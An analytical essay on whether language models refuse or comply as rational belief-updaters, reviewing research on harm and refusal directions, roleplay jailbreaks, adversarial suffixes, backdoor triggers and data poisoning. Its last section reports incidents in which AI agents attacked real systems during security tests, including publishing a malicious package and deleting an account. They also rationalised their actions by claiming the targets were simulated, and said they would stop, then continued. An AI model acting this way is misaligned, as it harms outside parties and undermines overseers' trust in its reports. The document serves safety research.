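*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last template token before the reply, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The researchers derived a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama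 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the forum version of the paper, objected that answering "No" to this question isn't refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may only elicit words that express refusal, and that it's an open question whether models represent a decision to decline at all. The objection weakens the interpretation of the refusal direction, but steering along the harm direction still changed the model's stated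 judgement.

Zhao and colleagues found that in some jailbreaks the refusal signal fell while the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged. The researchers used this signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

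But the harm direction may partly track the request's last token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed such a direction for 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of the last token explained where requests fell along it. After a correction for the last token, models trained in the same way still agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.74), so some signal remained. Zhao and colleagues' steering result is also hard to attribute to final tokens, which have no obvious bearing on a question about harm. Still, an engineer should check how the prompts end before treating a reading on this direction as the model's opinion.

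### What roleplay changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran the most detailed test of the rival account so far in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They gave four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters harmful requests, both plain and inside four fictional or professional frames. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4% of the plain requests but only 0 to 10.4% of the framed ones.

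For each harmful request the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic. They subtracted the average activations for the harmless versions from those for the harmful ones, once without roleplay (r) and once with it (δ). The share of the original difference that survived is calculated in the same way as a suffix's dominance:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

In three of the models, when roleplay undid a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that open the reply. When the model refused despite the roleplay, the score at the template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the weakening therefore occurred even when the model refused.

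The high score at the request shows that information about harm was still available, but the model could have changed its judgement after reading the rest of the prompt. Like a suffix, instructions that follow the request cannot alter the activations at the request, whatever the model infers from those instructions. The harmful and harmless versions also contain different words, which would produce some difference in the activations of any network.

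The interventions are stronger evidence. Adding the lost difference back at the template tokens raised the refusal rate to as much as 100%, and removing it from plain requests raised the non-refusal rate to as much as 96.8%. The researchers chose the intervention settings using the same requests on which they measured the effects, so these figures are exploratory.

They also divided each frame into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. Averaged over the models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. This is only weak evidence against a theory that explains jailbreaks by character, because a scenario also implies a role, and compliance was already high before the persona was added,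 which left less room for an increase.

Chowdhury and colleagues emphasise that each part's effect depends on the others, but simply adding up evidence would produce this too. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −4 for compliance, the scenario adds 2 and the instructions add 3. The scenario alone raises compliance by 10 percentage points, from 2% to 12%. With the instructions already present, it raises compliance by 46 points, from 27% to 73%.

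To test the scenario's internal effect, the researchers shifted the activations at the template tokens towards their average when the scenario was absent. With the closing instructions present and no persona, this reduced harmful compliance by amounts ranging from 13.2 points in Qwen3 to 71.7 in Gemma. But similar shifts also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit mostly made the models more likely to refuse in general, so it doesn't show that they regained the ability to act on their own judgement of harm.

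In Llama 3.1 8B, a few attention heads accounted for much of the scenario's effect on harmful compliance. Replacing the outputs of three heads with those recorded without the scenario cut compliance by 56.2 points. Inserting the outputs recorded with the scenario into runs without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points. The researchers suspected that the heads detect whether the prompt asks the model to act out an activity or to analyse it, which is the kind of inference the belief-updater picture would predict. Moving head outputs from "act out" prompts to "analyse" prompts did change compliance, but so did moving them between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction. The heads therefore seem to respond to wording as well as, or instead of, the difference between acting out and analysing.

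Some of these comparisons are confounded because, in the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system prompt and the framed ones didn't. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with a score of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the template tokens. Of the 258 requests in the final test, 230 had also appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced which parts of the network the researchers chose.

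### Reasoning that recognises the risk

A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of what it believes, since it may mention the harm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) mentions two incidents from 2026 that illustrate the competing accounts. In one, OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. In the other, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated, which would have made the attacks permissible. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which models in roleplay acknowledged safety risks in their reasoning and then complied.

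In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) applied a refusal probe to every token of a model's reasoning to find where recognizing a harmful request stops affecting the response. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at its final tokens. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Disabling a small set of attention heads that lowered the score brought attack success below 10% in poorly aligned models.

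Yin and colleagues describe the high score as an intention to refuse. But their refused examples came from a set of harmful requests and the others from ordinary chat, so the probe could have learned to detect dangerous subjects. At the end, its score might instead reflect the word the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe for cases where Qwen3 1.7B declined to answer a factual question. The ten tokens most strongly associated with the probe were all versions of "as", the word that opened nearly all of those refusals. The score of such a probe would also drop just before a compliant reply, without explaining why the model complied. The experiment on attention heads is better evidence for a broken link because it changed what the models did.

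To study how written justifications arise, Khursheed and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both these models and the original for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Training on the rules slowed the shift towards harmful answers but didn't prevent it. Halfway through, the rule-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of disguised requests in a separate test, compared with 82% for the original. By the end the rates were about the same, but the reasoning differed. The rule-trained models argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon", while the original model did so before 34%.

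The rule-trained models' arguments for complying probably weren't necessary for compliance, since the original model complied about as often and usually gave no such argument. The arguments look more like a result of the earlier training, which had taught the models to consult their rules, than a sign that the models had changed their minds about the requests. To find out whether the arguments also cause compliance, researchers would have to remove or alter them and let the model continue. Reminding the models of their rules did not restore refusals to their earlier level. The experiment used one moderately sized model and a deliberately artificial reward, so the 92% isn't an estimate for commercial systems.

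### When a belief fails to predict a choice

A stated or decoded belief is useful to an engineer only if it helps predict what the model will do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a test that needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate chat, what to do about the patient. If the stated probability includes all the information the model has about whether a patient has the disease, then among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice of action should not help predict who has it.

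Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and chooses to treat 50 of them. If 40% of the treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones turn out to be ill, the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities left out. The experiments found such gaps in four medical settings, though they were small for the strongest models. A model that acted at random and reported random probabilities would show no such gap, so the paper also checks whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

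Even a belief that predicts a model's current choice may not predict its choice after new evidence. One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 50% forecast of heads, but two more heads raise the first forecast to 67% and the second only to 52%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight nine open models gave to old tosses relative to new ones. A record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones, depending on the model, and a summary of the same tosses carried as much as 9 to 151. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, both forms carried as much weight as 58 to 67 new tosses.

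Li and colleagues also steered the activations so that a model made the forecast it would have made after seeing a record of coin tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased the steered belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A safety team that steers a model towards "this request is harmful" and sees a refusal has tested only the current reply, and the user's next message might undo the effect. Coin forecasts are very different from refusals, though, so someone would need to test this on refusals directly.

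In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harm direction controlled the answer to a question about harm, but some jailbroken models with a high harm signal still complied. One objection is that a belief is whatever drives behaviour, so a model that complies did not believe in any useful sense that the request was harmful. But behaviour also includes the model's answers to other questions, such as the one about harm. Whether the harm signal counts as a belief depends partly on how we define belief. For an engineer, it matters more which behaviours the signal controls, and it does not always control refusal.

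### Which jailbreaks change the inference?

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack by measuring the harm and refusal signals before the reply began. Persona framing left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. Automated rewriting of the request did the reverse, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The lower harm signal under rewriting and code looks like a changed inference about whether the request is harmful.

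The rewriting result also shows that an active signal along the refusal direction is not sufficient for a refusal, since the model complied anyway. During the replies, both signals rose strongly after persona framing and rewriting, and more moderately after code disguises, but the model kept giving the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the signals came too late to change a reply that was already under way, which fits the earlier evidence that the opening of an answer tends to shape the rest. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a harm-related signal at the reply's positions in models that generate text by diffusion, filling in a reply over several passes. The signal was also high for some harmless requests that the models refused, so the paper does not conclude that it encodes harm alone.

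Other evidence conflicts with a tidy division by type of attack. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models tested. Zhao and colleagues' detector caught most persuasion attacks on Qwen2, although persuasion also works by rewording. The studies used different models, prompts and directions. The problem with final tokens could also affect any measurement at the end of a request.

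A model can also comply because it fails to recognize the harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared harmful requests stated outright with the same requests split into fragments that the model had to combine. When no filler text was added, models responded safely to 100% of the explicit requests but only 52 to 60% of the fragmented ones. The natural explanation is that the models failed to infer the harmful aim, though these figures don't rule out the possibility that they inferred it and helped anyway.

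| Kind of jailbreak | Most likely failure | Extent of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or roleplay | Broken link, or an inferred role that complies | Signals and interventions in several open models, mostly 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Rewritten request | Changed inference about the request | Signals in two small open models; conflicting results for persuasion |
| Request disguised as code | Changed inference about the request | Signals in the same two models |
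| Request split into fragments | Failed inference about the aim | Behaviour of several models on 520 requests; no internal measurements |
| Adversarial suffix | Broken link | Interventions mainly in small open models |

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between the harm and refusal signals by training models so that the two rise together, both before and during the reply. This cut the average success of four kinds of attack by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The training also included examples of written refusals, which may account for some of the gain.

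For roleplay, it remains unclear whether a broken link or an inferred role explains compliance, because both predict a strong harm signal and a weak refusal signal. To tell them apart, researchers would need to identify the role the model has inferred and change it inside the network without making the model more likely to refuse in general. If the inferred role is responsible, the model should start refusing harmful requests again but still answer harmless ones in character. Llama and Gemma did not keep answering harmless requests in character after the edits in Chowdhury and colleagues' study.

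## When does a trigger count as evidence?

Defenders of the belief-updater picture have explained each awkward result so far. They say that pages of nonsense suggest a strange conversation, an unreadable string might pass for a coded request, and a scenario implies a role. The general argument behind these explanations is the hardest objection to answer. Training taught the model which inputs go with which replies, so the model has its own likelihoods, which needn't match a human reader's. If an input makes the model comply, then the input was evidence for complying under those likelihoods.

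### Any behaviour can be written as a posterior

The objection is correct, but only because it excludes nothing. Take any set of prompts, and let f(x) be the share of the time that a model complies with prompt x. Pick any weights w(x) that add up to 1, to stand for how common each prompt is, and let π = Σ w(x)·f(x), the average compliance rate. Then define

P(x | comply) = w(x)·f(x) / π

P(x | refuse) = w(x)·(1 − f(x)) / (1 − π)

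With π as the prior, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of exactly f(x) for every prompt.

Suppose a model complies with a request 2% of the time when the request appears alone and 60% of the time when a certain string follows it. If the two prompts are equally common, the overall compliance rate π is 31%. The string then appears in 96.8% of the compliant cases and 29.0% of the refusals, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. Updating prior odds of 31 to 69 by this ratio gives a posterior probability of 60%. If the string had lowered compliance or had no effect, the same calculation would have produced different likelihoods and fit just as perfectly.

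The recipe computes the likelihoods from the behaviour they are supposed to explain, which leaves the claim without content. Any independent restriction on the likelihoods gives it some. In the example, adding the string multiplied the odds of compliance by 73.5. If we require the same multiplier for every request, a compliance rate of 10% should rise to 89%, and an experiment could show that it doesn't.

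### The same quarrel about human minds

Psychologists had this dispute around 2011, when many explained perception and reasoning as nearly optimal Bayesian inference. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticised theories that derive behaviour from the task and the environment with little attention to mechanism. Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that nobody held the view Jones and Love criticised, since Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and compare rival models rigorously.

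A year later Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, used specific cases to argue that Bayesian models of the mind are unfalsifiable. One model assumed that people expect slow motion and rely on this expectation when they can't see well, which would explain why objects seem to move more slowly in poor viewing conditions. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move faster at low contrast. Defenders of the model answered that it could fit such data with a prior that increases at high speeds. A model of reading used a prior based on how common each word is, but its author allowed the prior to reflect other influences, such as the age at which people learn a word.

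The third case concerns aims instead of beliefs. Football goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. One study called jumping early optimal, on the grounds that a goalkeeper also wants to be seen trying and feels worse about a goal after standing still. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, the study could have called that optimal too by assuming different aims.

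Each of these adjustments has a counterpart for language models. If a string works on one model but not another, the second may have had a stronger prior against complying. If harmless filler weakens refusals, the filler must have suggested something. If a model recognises a malicious user and helps anyway, it may put little weight on the harm. Any of these explanations could be right in a particular case, but an analyst who can choose among them after seeing the result can explain every result. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* points to further freedom in choosing which tasks to study and which probabilistic model to use for each.

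Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, from a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Experiments can refute a model but can't directly refute a framework, whether it is Bayesian psychology or the germ theory of disease. A framework is worth keeping if it generates new predictions that experiments confirm, and it fails if its models need constant patching. Griffiths and colleagues add that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, and that Bayesian modelers at least have to state theirs explicitly.

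Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, accepted this test but said Bayesian models rarely pass it, because they seldom predict anything that simpler theories miss. They also thought different priors and likelihoods would often fit the same data just as well.

For an engineer, the claim that language models are belief-updaters is a framework that no experiment will settle. An engineer can test a specific model, such as "each example of compliance doubles the odds that this language model will comply", which an afternoon of testing could refute.

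### Does the mechanism matter?

Griffiths and colleagues also relied on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. A computational-level theory describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. An algorithmic-level theory describes the representations and steps the system uses, and an implementational-level theory describes the physical parts that carry them out. Aerodynamics explains bird flight at the computational level without mentioning bone or muscle, so an anatomist's account doesn't compete with it. Similarly, discovering that an adversarial suffix crowds out the request in the network's attention wouldn't count against the belief-updater picture, which isn't about attention.

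This answers one bad argument, that the picture must be false because no part of the network multiplies probabilities. But a theory at the computational level still predicts outputs, and its level doesn't excuse it when it predicts a refusal and the model complies. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), a commentary on Jones and Love, likewise concluded that Bayesian models should meet the same empirical standards as any others.

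In a footnote, Griffiths and colleagues say that a correct account of a mechanism should fit behaviour better than a correct account of its function, because only the former captures deviations caused by the mechanism's limits. A psychologist who wants to know why people generally see what they see can often tolerate those deviations, but an attacker looks for them. Automated suffix search keeps whatever string moves the network furthest from refusing, so it tends to find inputs on which the mechanism deviates from the ideal solution.

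### What Wald's theorem licenses

Defenders who want a mathematical guarantee that any competent system is Bayesian usually cite the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about decision rules, which specify an action for each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, which hold when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. Under these conditions, a system that follows an admissible rule therefore acts as if it had a prior and updated it.

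The theorem takes the likelihoods as given, though, and this makes it much less helpful to the defender than it sounds. Consider a model that has to decide whether to refuse users who may be malicious or honest, and whose requests are worded as follows:

| Wording of the request | Malicious users | Honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 10% | 70% |
| Doubtful | 30% | 25% |
| Alarming | 60% | 5% |

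A meaningless string appears in half of all messages, regardless of who writes them or how they are worded. The model refuses doubtful and alarming requests unless the string is present, so it refuses 45% of malicious users and 15% of honest ones. A rule that ignored the string and refused only alarming requests would refuse 60% of malicious users and 5% of honest ones. That rule is better on both counts, so the model's rule is inadmissible, and no prior can make it Bayesian.

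Someone defending the belief-updating account can make it fit only by changing the table, for example by claiming that honest users add the string more often, which someone could check.

The theorem shows that if a model's behaviour is admissible for a problem with stated likelihoods and losses, some prior would justify it. It doesn't show that training produces admissible behaviour or that the network represents a prior. The prior needn't be sensible either. For example, a model that refuses every request is optimal for someone who is certain that every user is malicious.

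### Fixing the standard in advance

Whether a trigger counts as evidence depends on the standard used to judge it. A standard consists of the relevant hypotheses and the probability of an input feature under each of them, given the rest of the context. Whoever sets it must do so before looking at how the model responds. A feature is evidence under that standard if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. If the ratio is 1, within a margin agreed beforehand, and the feature still changes the model's behaviour, it is a non-evidential trigger.

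Many features carry a little evidence and have a large effect. For these, the useful quantity is the part of the shift that the evidence doesn't justify:

excess shift = log(observed odds ratio) − log(likelihood ratio on the standard)

In the earlier sycophancy example, a user's bare opinion justified a ratio of 1.2, but the model moved as if the ratio were 5.4. The excess is ln(5.4/1.2), or about 1.5.

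An engineer can use several standards to judge whether a trigger counts as evidence. One is the ratio, in ordinary text, of how often the trigger precedes compliant replies to how often it precedes refusals. Another is the judgment of a reader who knows how users and attackers write. A third is the full training data, including anything an attacker inserted.

Different ways of judging whether a trigger is evidence can give different results for the same input. An adversarial suffix is too rare in ordinary text to count, so the engineer has to decide beforehand to treat it as one example of gibberish. An informed reader would see it as a sign of an attack and give it a likelihood ratio below 1. The training record would normally contain nothing about it.

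The list of hypotheses must also be specified, because probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Wu uses the philosopher David Hume's example of a die with one mark on four faces and another mark on the other two. If all six faces are equally likely, the two marks are not. Similarly, if someone gives equal weight to every imaginable character, how likely compliance looks beforehand depends on how many compliant characters they list.

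### A phrase that makes a model agree

Backdoors are behaviours planted in training that appear only with a chosen trigger. They make a good test case because the researchers who build them know exactly what the training data contained. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) planted a harmless backdoor in small models, mainly one with 360 million parameters, while fine-tuning them to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In 12.5% of the training examples, a two-word trigger came before the question, and the reply agreed with the user's suggestion whether or not it was right. Other examples had correct replies but began with decoys, which were phrases that shared a word with the trigger.

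Khilar then tested the models on 96 prompts without the phrase and 96 with it. Without the phrase, they answered about 88% correctly, but with it they followed the user's wrong answer nearly 100% of the time.

With the phrase, all 96 answers agreed with the user, so Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of agreement at 97/98, or odds of 97 to 1. Without it, at most 12% of answers agreed, which gives odds of at most 12 to 88. The phrase therefore multiplied the odds of agreement by at least about 700.

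To an engineer who hasn't seen the training data, a couple of unrelated nouns before a question have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the whole shift is excess. To one who has seen it, the phrase is excellent evidence that agreement will follow. About 250 of the roughly 2,050 training examples began with the phrase, and agreement followed every time, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 99.6% probability of agreement.

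The verdict also depends on the question, as the table shows.

| Standard | Hypothesis | Likelihood ratio of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The reply will agree with the user | About 1 |
| Poisoned training data | The reply will agree with the user | Very high |
| Poisoned training data | The user's answer is correct | About 1 |

The last row assumes that the phrase was no more common before right suggestions than before wrong ones. If so, even someone who had read the poisoned data would learn nothing about geography from the phrase. It predicts what text comes next, which is what training rewards, but gives no reason to think the user is right. The claim that the model treats the phrase as evidence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the phrase is evidence for.

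The belief-updater picture is right about this case by the training-data standard, but the case gives it only modest support, because a lookup table that stored the phrase and the response to it would behave the same way.

An engineer who lacks the training data may be able to recover some of it. Khilar compared the changes in a suspect model's weights with those that ordinary fine-tuning produces, then ranked every token by how unusually the suspect model's changes acted on it. In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two kinds of model, the top-ranked word or word fragment came from the trigger. Across six backdoors, deleting the recovered piece from the prompt cut agreement with wrong answers from 100% to 5% on average, without reducing accuracy on ordinary prompts. The method has not been tested on models above half a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows about it can defeat it.

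### Counting poisoned documents

An attacker who can place documents on the web may be able to plant a backdoor even in a large language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. People used to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, and *SilentCall (2026)* reports the same from 161 fine-tuning runs on a small model.

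This result is less surprising if we think of the model as a belief-updater. To predict what follows a rare phrase, a reasoner looks at the documents that contain it. If there are 250 of them and gibberish follows the phrase in each, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 251/252 that gibberish will follow it again, and adding a billion documents without the phrase doesn't change that probability.

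The same formula, Laplace's rule, is wrong about how much evidence is needed. A smaller set of poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor, although the rule would already have predicted gibberish with about 99% confidence. Souly and colleagues suspect that a network needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, a requirement that has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. As with insecure code, training seems to shift the model in the direction the evidence supports, but not in proportion to the amount of evidence.

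Later training on clean data gives similarly mixed results. Text without the trigger provides no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so a belief-updater would keep the backdoor. In Khilar's experiments, one pass through clean examples left the backdoor almost unchanged, with 99% agreement. But when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for much longer, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened through forgetting, which Bayes' rule does not explain.

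The models also nearly always behaved normally when Souly and colleagues gave them phrases that looked similar to the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors (2026)* found that a small fine-tuned model scored between 94.5% and 96.8% on a clean test set regardless of how many poisoned examples it had seen. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the full safety training of a commercial model, and this is still uncertain.

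### Triggers that mean something

Many backdoor triggers aren't arbitrary. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compares syntactic triggers, which are particular tokens, with semantic triggers, which are subjects such as a certain politician. In its scenario, a model's own builder wants the model to give biased answers on the subject. Both kinds of trigger worked over more than 1,000 evaluations, so a trigger doesn't need a meaning of its own to control a model.

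A semantic trigger is harder to classify. Suppose 60% of what people write about a politician is negative, compared with 50% for politicians in general. The name then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a negative text. If a backdoored model is negative 95% of the time, the odds of a negative text are 19 times the general odds, and the excess shift in log odds is log(19/1.5), or about 2.5. The name is evidence, but it justifies only a small part of the shift.

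Das and colleagues also found that semantic triggers were generally better at producing negative bias, and that positive bias was hard to produce with either kind of trigger. Someone defending the view that models update beliefs rationally could explain this by assuming the models have a prior against praise, but could have explained the opposite results just as well by assuming a prior against criticism.

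Attention patterns alone don't show whether a trigger is learned evidence or a bug, so telling them apart requires the training data. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, studied backdoored models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In a clean review, some attention heads concentrated on a telling word such as "brilliant", but when the trigger "entirely" was present, they concentrated on that instead. An adversarial suffix draws attention away from a request in much the same way. Yet "entirely" really was the best clue to the label in the poisoned training data, whereas nobody has found training data that would make a suffix a clue to anything.

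### How an idealisation earns its place

The best defence of the belief-updater picture is that it can be worth using even if models are not Bayesian in every detail, as long as it predicts cases that nobody has yet examined. Both sides of the psychological debate accepted this test, and the picture has passed it several times. It predicted the effect of examples at steering strengths left out of the fit, and it suggested that asking for a flaw in the training data would keep the flaw from spreading.

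Explanations devised after the result is known deserve less credit. *Post hoc rationalism in science (2011)* describes the habit of calling judgements rational once the data are in, and presents Bayesian psychology as only one instance of it. The explanation above for why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share was also devised after the fact, but it makes a testable prediction. If the trigger phrase also appears in many clean documents, followed by normal text, those documents are evidence against the backdoor, so the number of poisoned documents needed should grow in step with the number of these clean documents. If the number needed stays constant, the explanation is wrong.

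A similar test could settle the dispute over a particular adversarial suffix. Researchers could take the likelihoods from the model itself, as Imran and colleagues did with ordinary sentences. They would describe an assistant that complies with everything, then one that refuses harmful requests, and measure the probability the model assigns to the suffix in a message to each. If the suffix raises compliance from 1% to 60%, the belief-updating account requires a ratio of about 150 between the two probabilities. A ratio near 1 would mean that the suffix isn't evidence for complying, even under the model's own likelihoods.

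## Which safety decisions go wrong, and how can an engineer tell?

Anyone who deploys a language model has to decide which inputs to block, how many warnings to write, how many versions of a prompt to test and how far to trust the model's own judgement. Someone who thinks of the model as a rational belief-updater may base these decisions on six inferences, each of which is true some of the time: that meaningless text is harmless, that enough safety instructions will outweigh an attack, that danger grows gradually, that testing one prompt order is enough, that a model which recognises harm will refuse, and that clear evidence will correct a model's false assumption.

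### Inputs, instructions and tests

Most meaningless text is probably harmless, so the first inference looks safer in testing than it is. If one string in a million undid a refusal, a tester who tried a thousand random strings would have a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker's search isn't random, so the rarity of dangerous strings gives little protection. The experiments on length showed that ordinary filler can do damage too, although those prompts also contained a malicious instruction.

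Safety instructions can outweigh an attack, but their number is a poor measure of their strength. Repeating a rule ten times provides no more evidence than stating it once. Adding a batch of refusals did not stop the 205-example attack that Anil and colleagues tested, but adding a written warning nearly always did. An engineer can rely on an instruction after measuring its effect in the position it will have in the product.

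In the persona experiments, danger grew gradually only when measured in log-odds. Suppose each message in a conversation doubles the odds of compliance. If the model complies 1% of the time, seven more messages raise that to 56%. A monitor that triggers only once bad replies are noticeable therefore leaves very little time to react. An engineer who can read the model's probabilities can set the threshold on log-odds and detect the rise while compliance is still at 0.01%, about 13 messages before it reaches even odds. A threshold on context length would not catch an adversarial suffix short enough to fit on one line.

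Testing one prompt order is enough if meaningless changes of order don't affect the model's replies, and some recent models come close to that on factual questions. For a new task, an engineer has to try several orders to find out. If 5% of the orders led to an unsafe reply, a test of one random order would miss the problem 95% of the time, and the engineer would need to test 59 random orders for a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. Ten documents can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, so an attacker would have about 180,000 unsafe orders to choose from.

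Recognition and refusal usually go together, but roleplay can separate them, and even a model's stated commitment to stop is weak evidence that it will. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers paused the record of a hacking exercise at many points and asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225 cases, it then continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans.

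### Models that took the internet for a simulation

The model had plenty of evidence that its target was real. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. The safeguards that limit hacking by released Claude models were off, as is normal in such tests. The incidents spanned seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

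Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a Python package whose name was still unclaimed on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It decided to publish malicious code under that name. It took more than a thousand actions to open an account, including searching for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines then installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter its owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

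Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the first account of this case and two others. It treated them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

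The written reasoning shows why the first account seemed plausible. When Mythos 5 ran into PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this looked like the real internet. In its next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on real people, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors.

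The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not say whether the rest were real.

They also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went online around action 1,400.

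Two other incidents went differently. In the first, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model went looking for the machine, spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines until it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable, then downloaded user records and deleted an account. In the remaining incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the setup stopped it from quitting.

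To find out what drove these decisions, the researchers edited the records and re-ran the models from chosen points.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the planned route |
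| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Company details made to look fake | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning started with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it read-only |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

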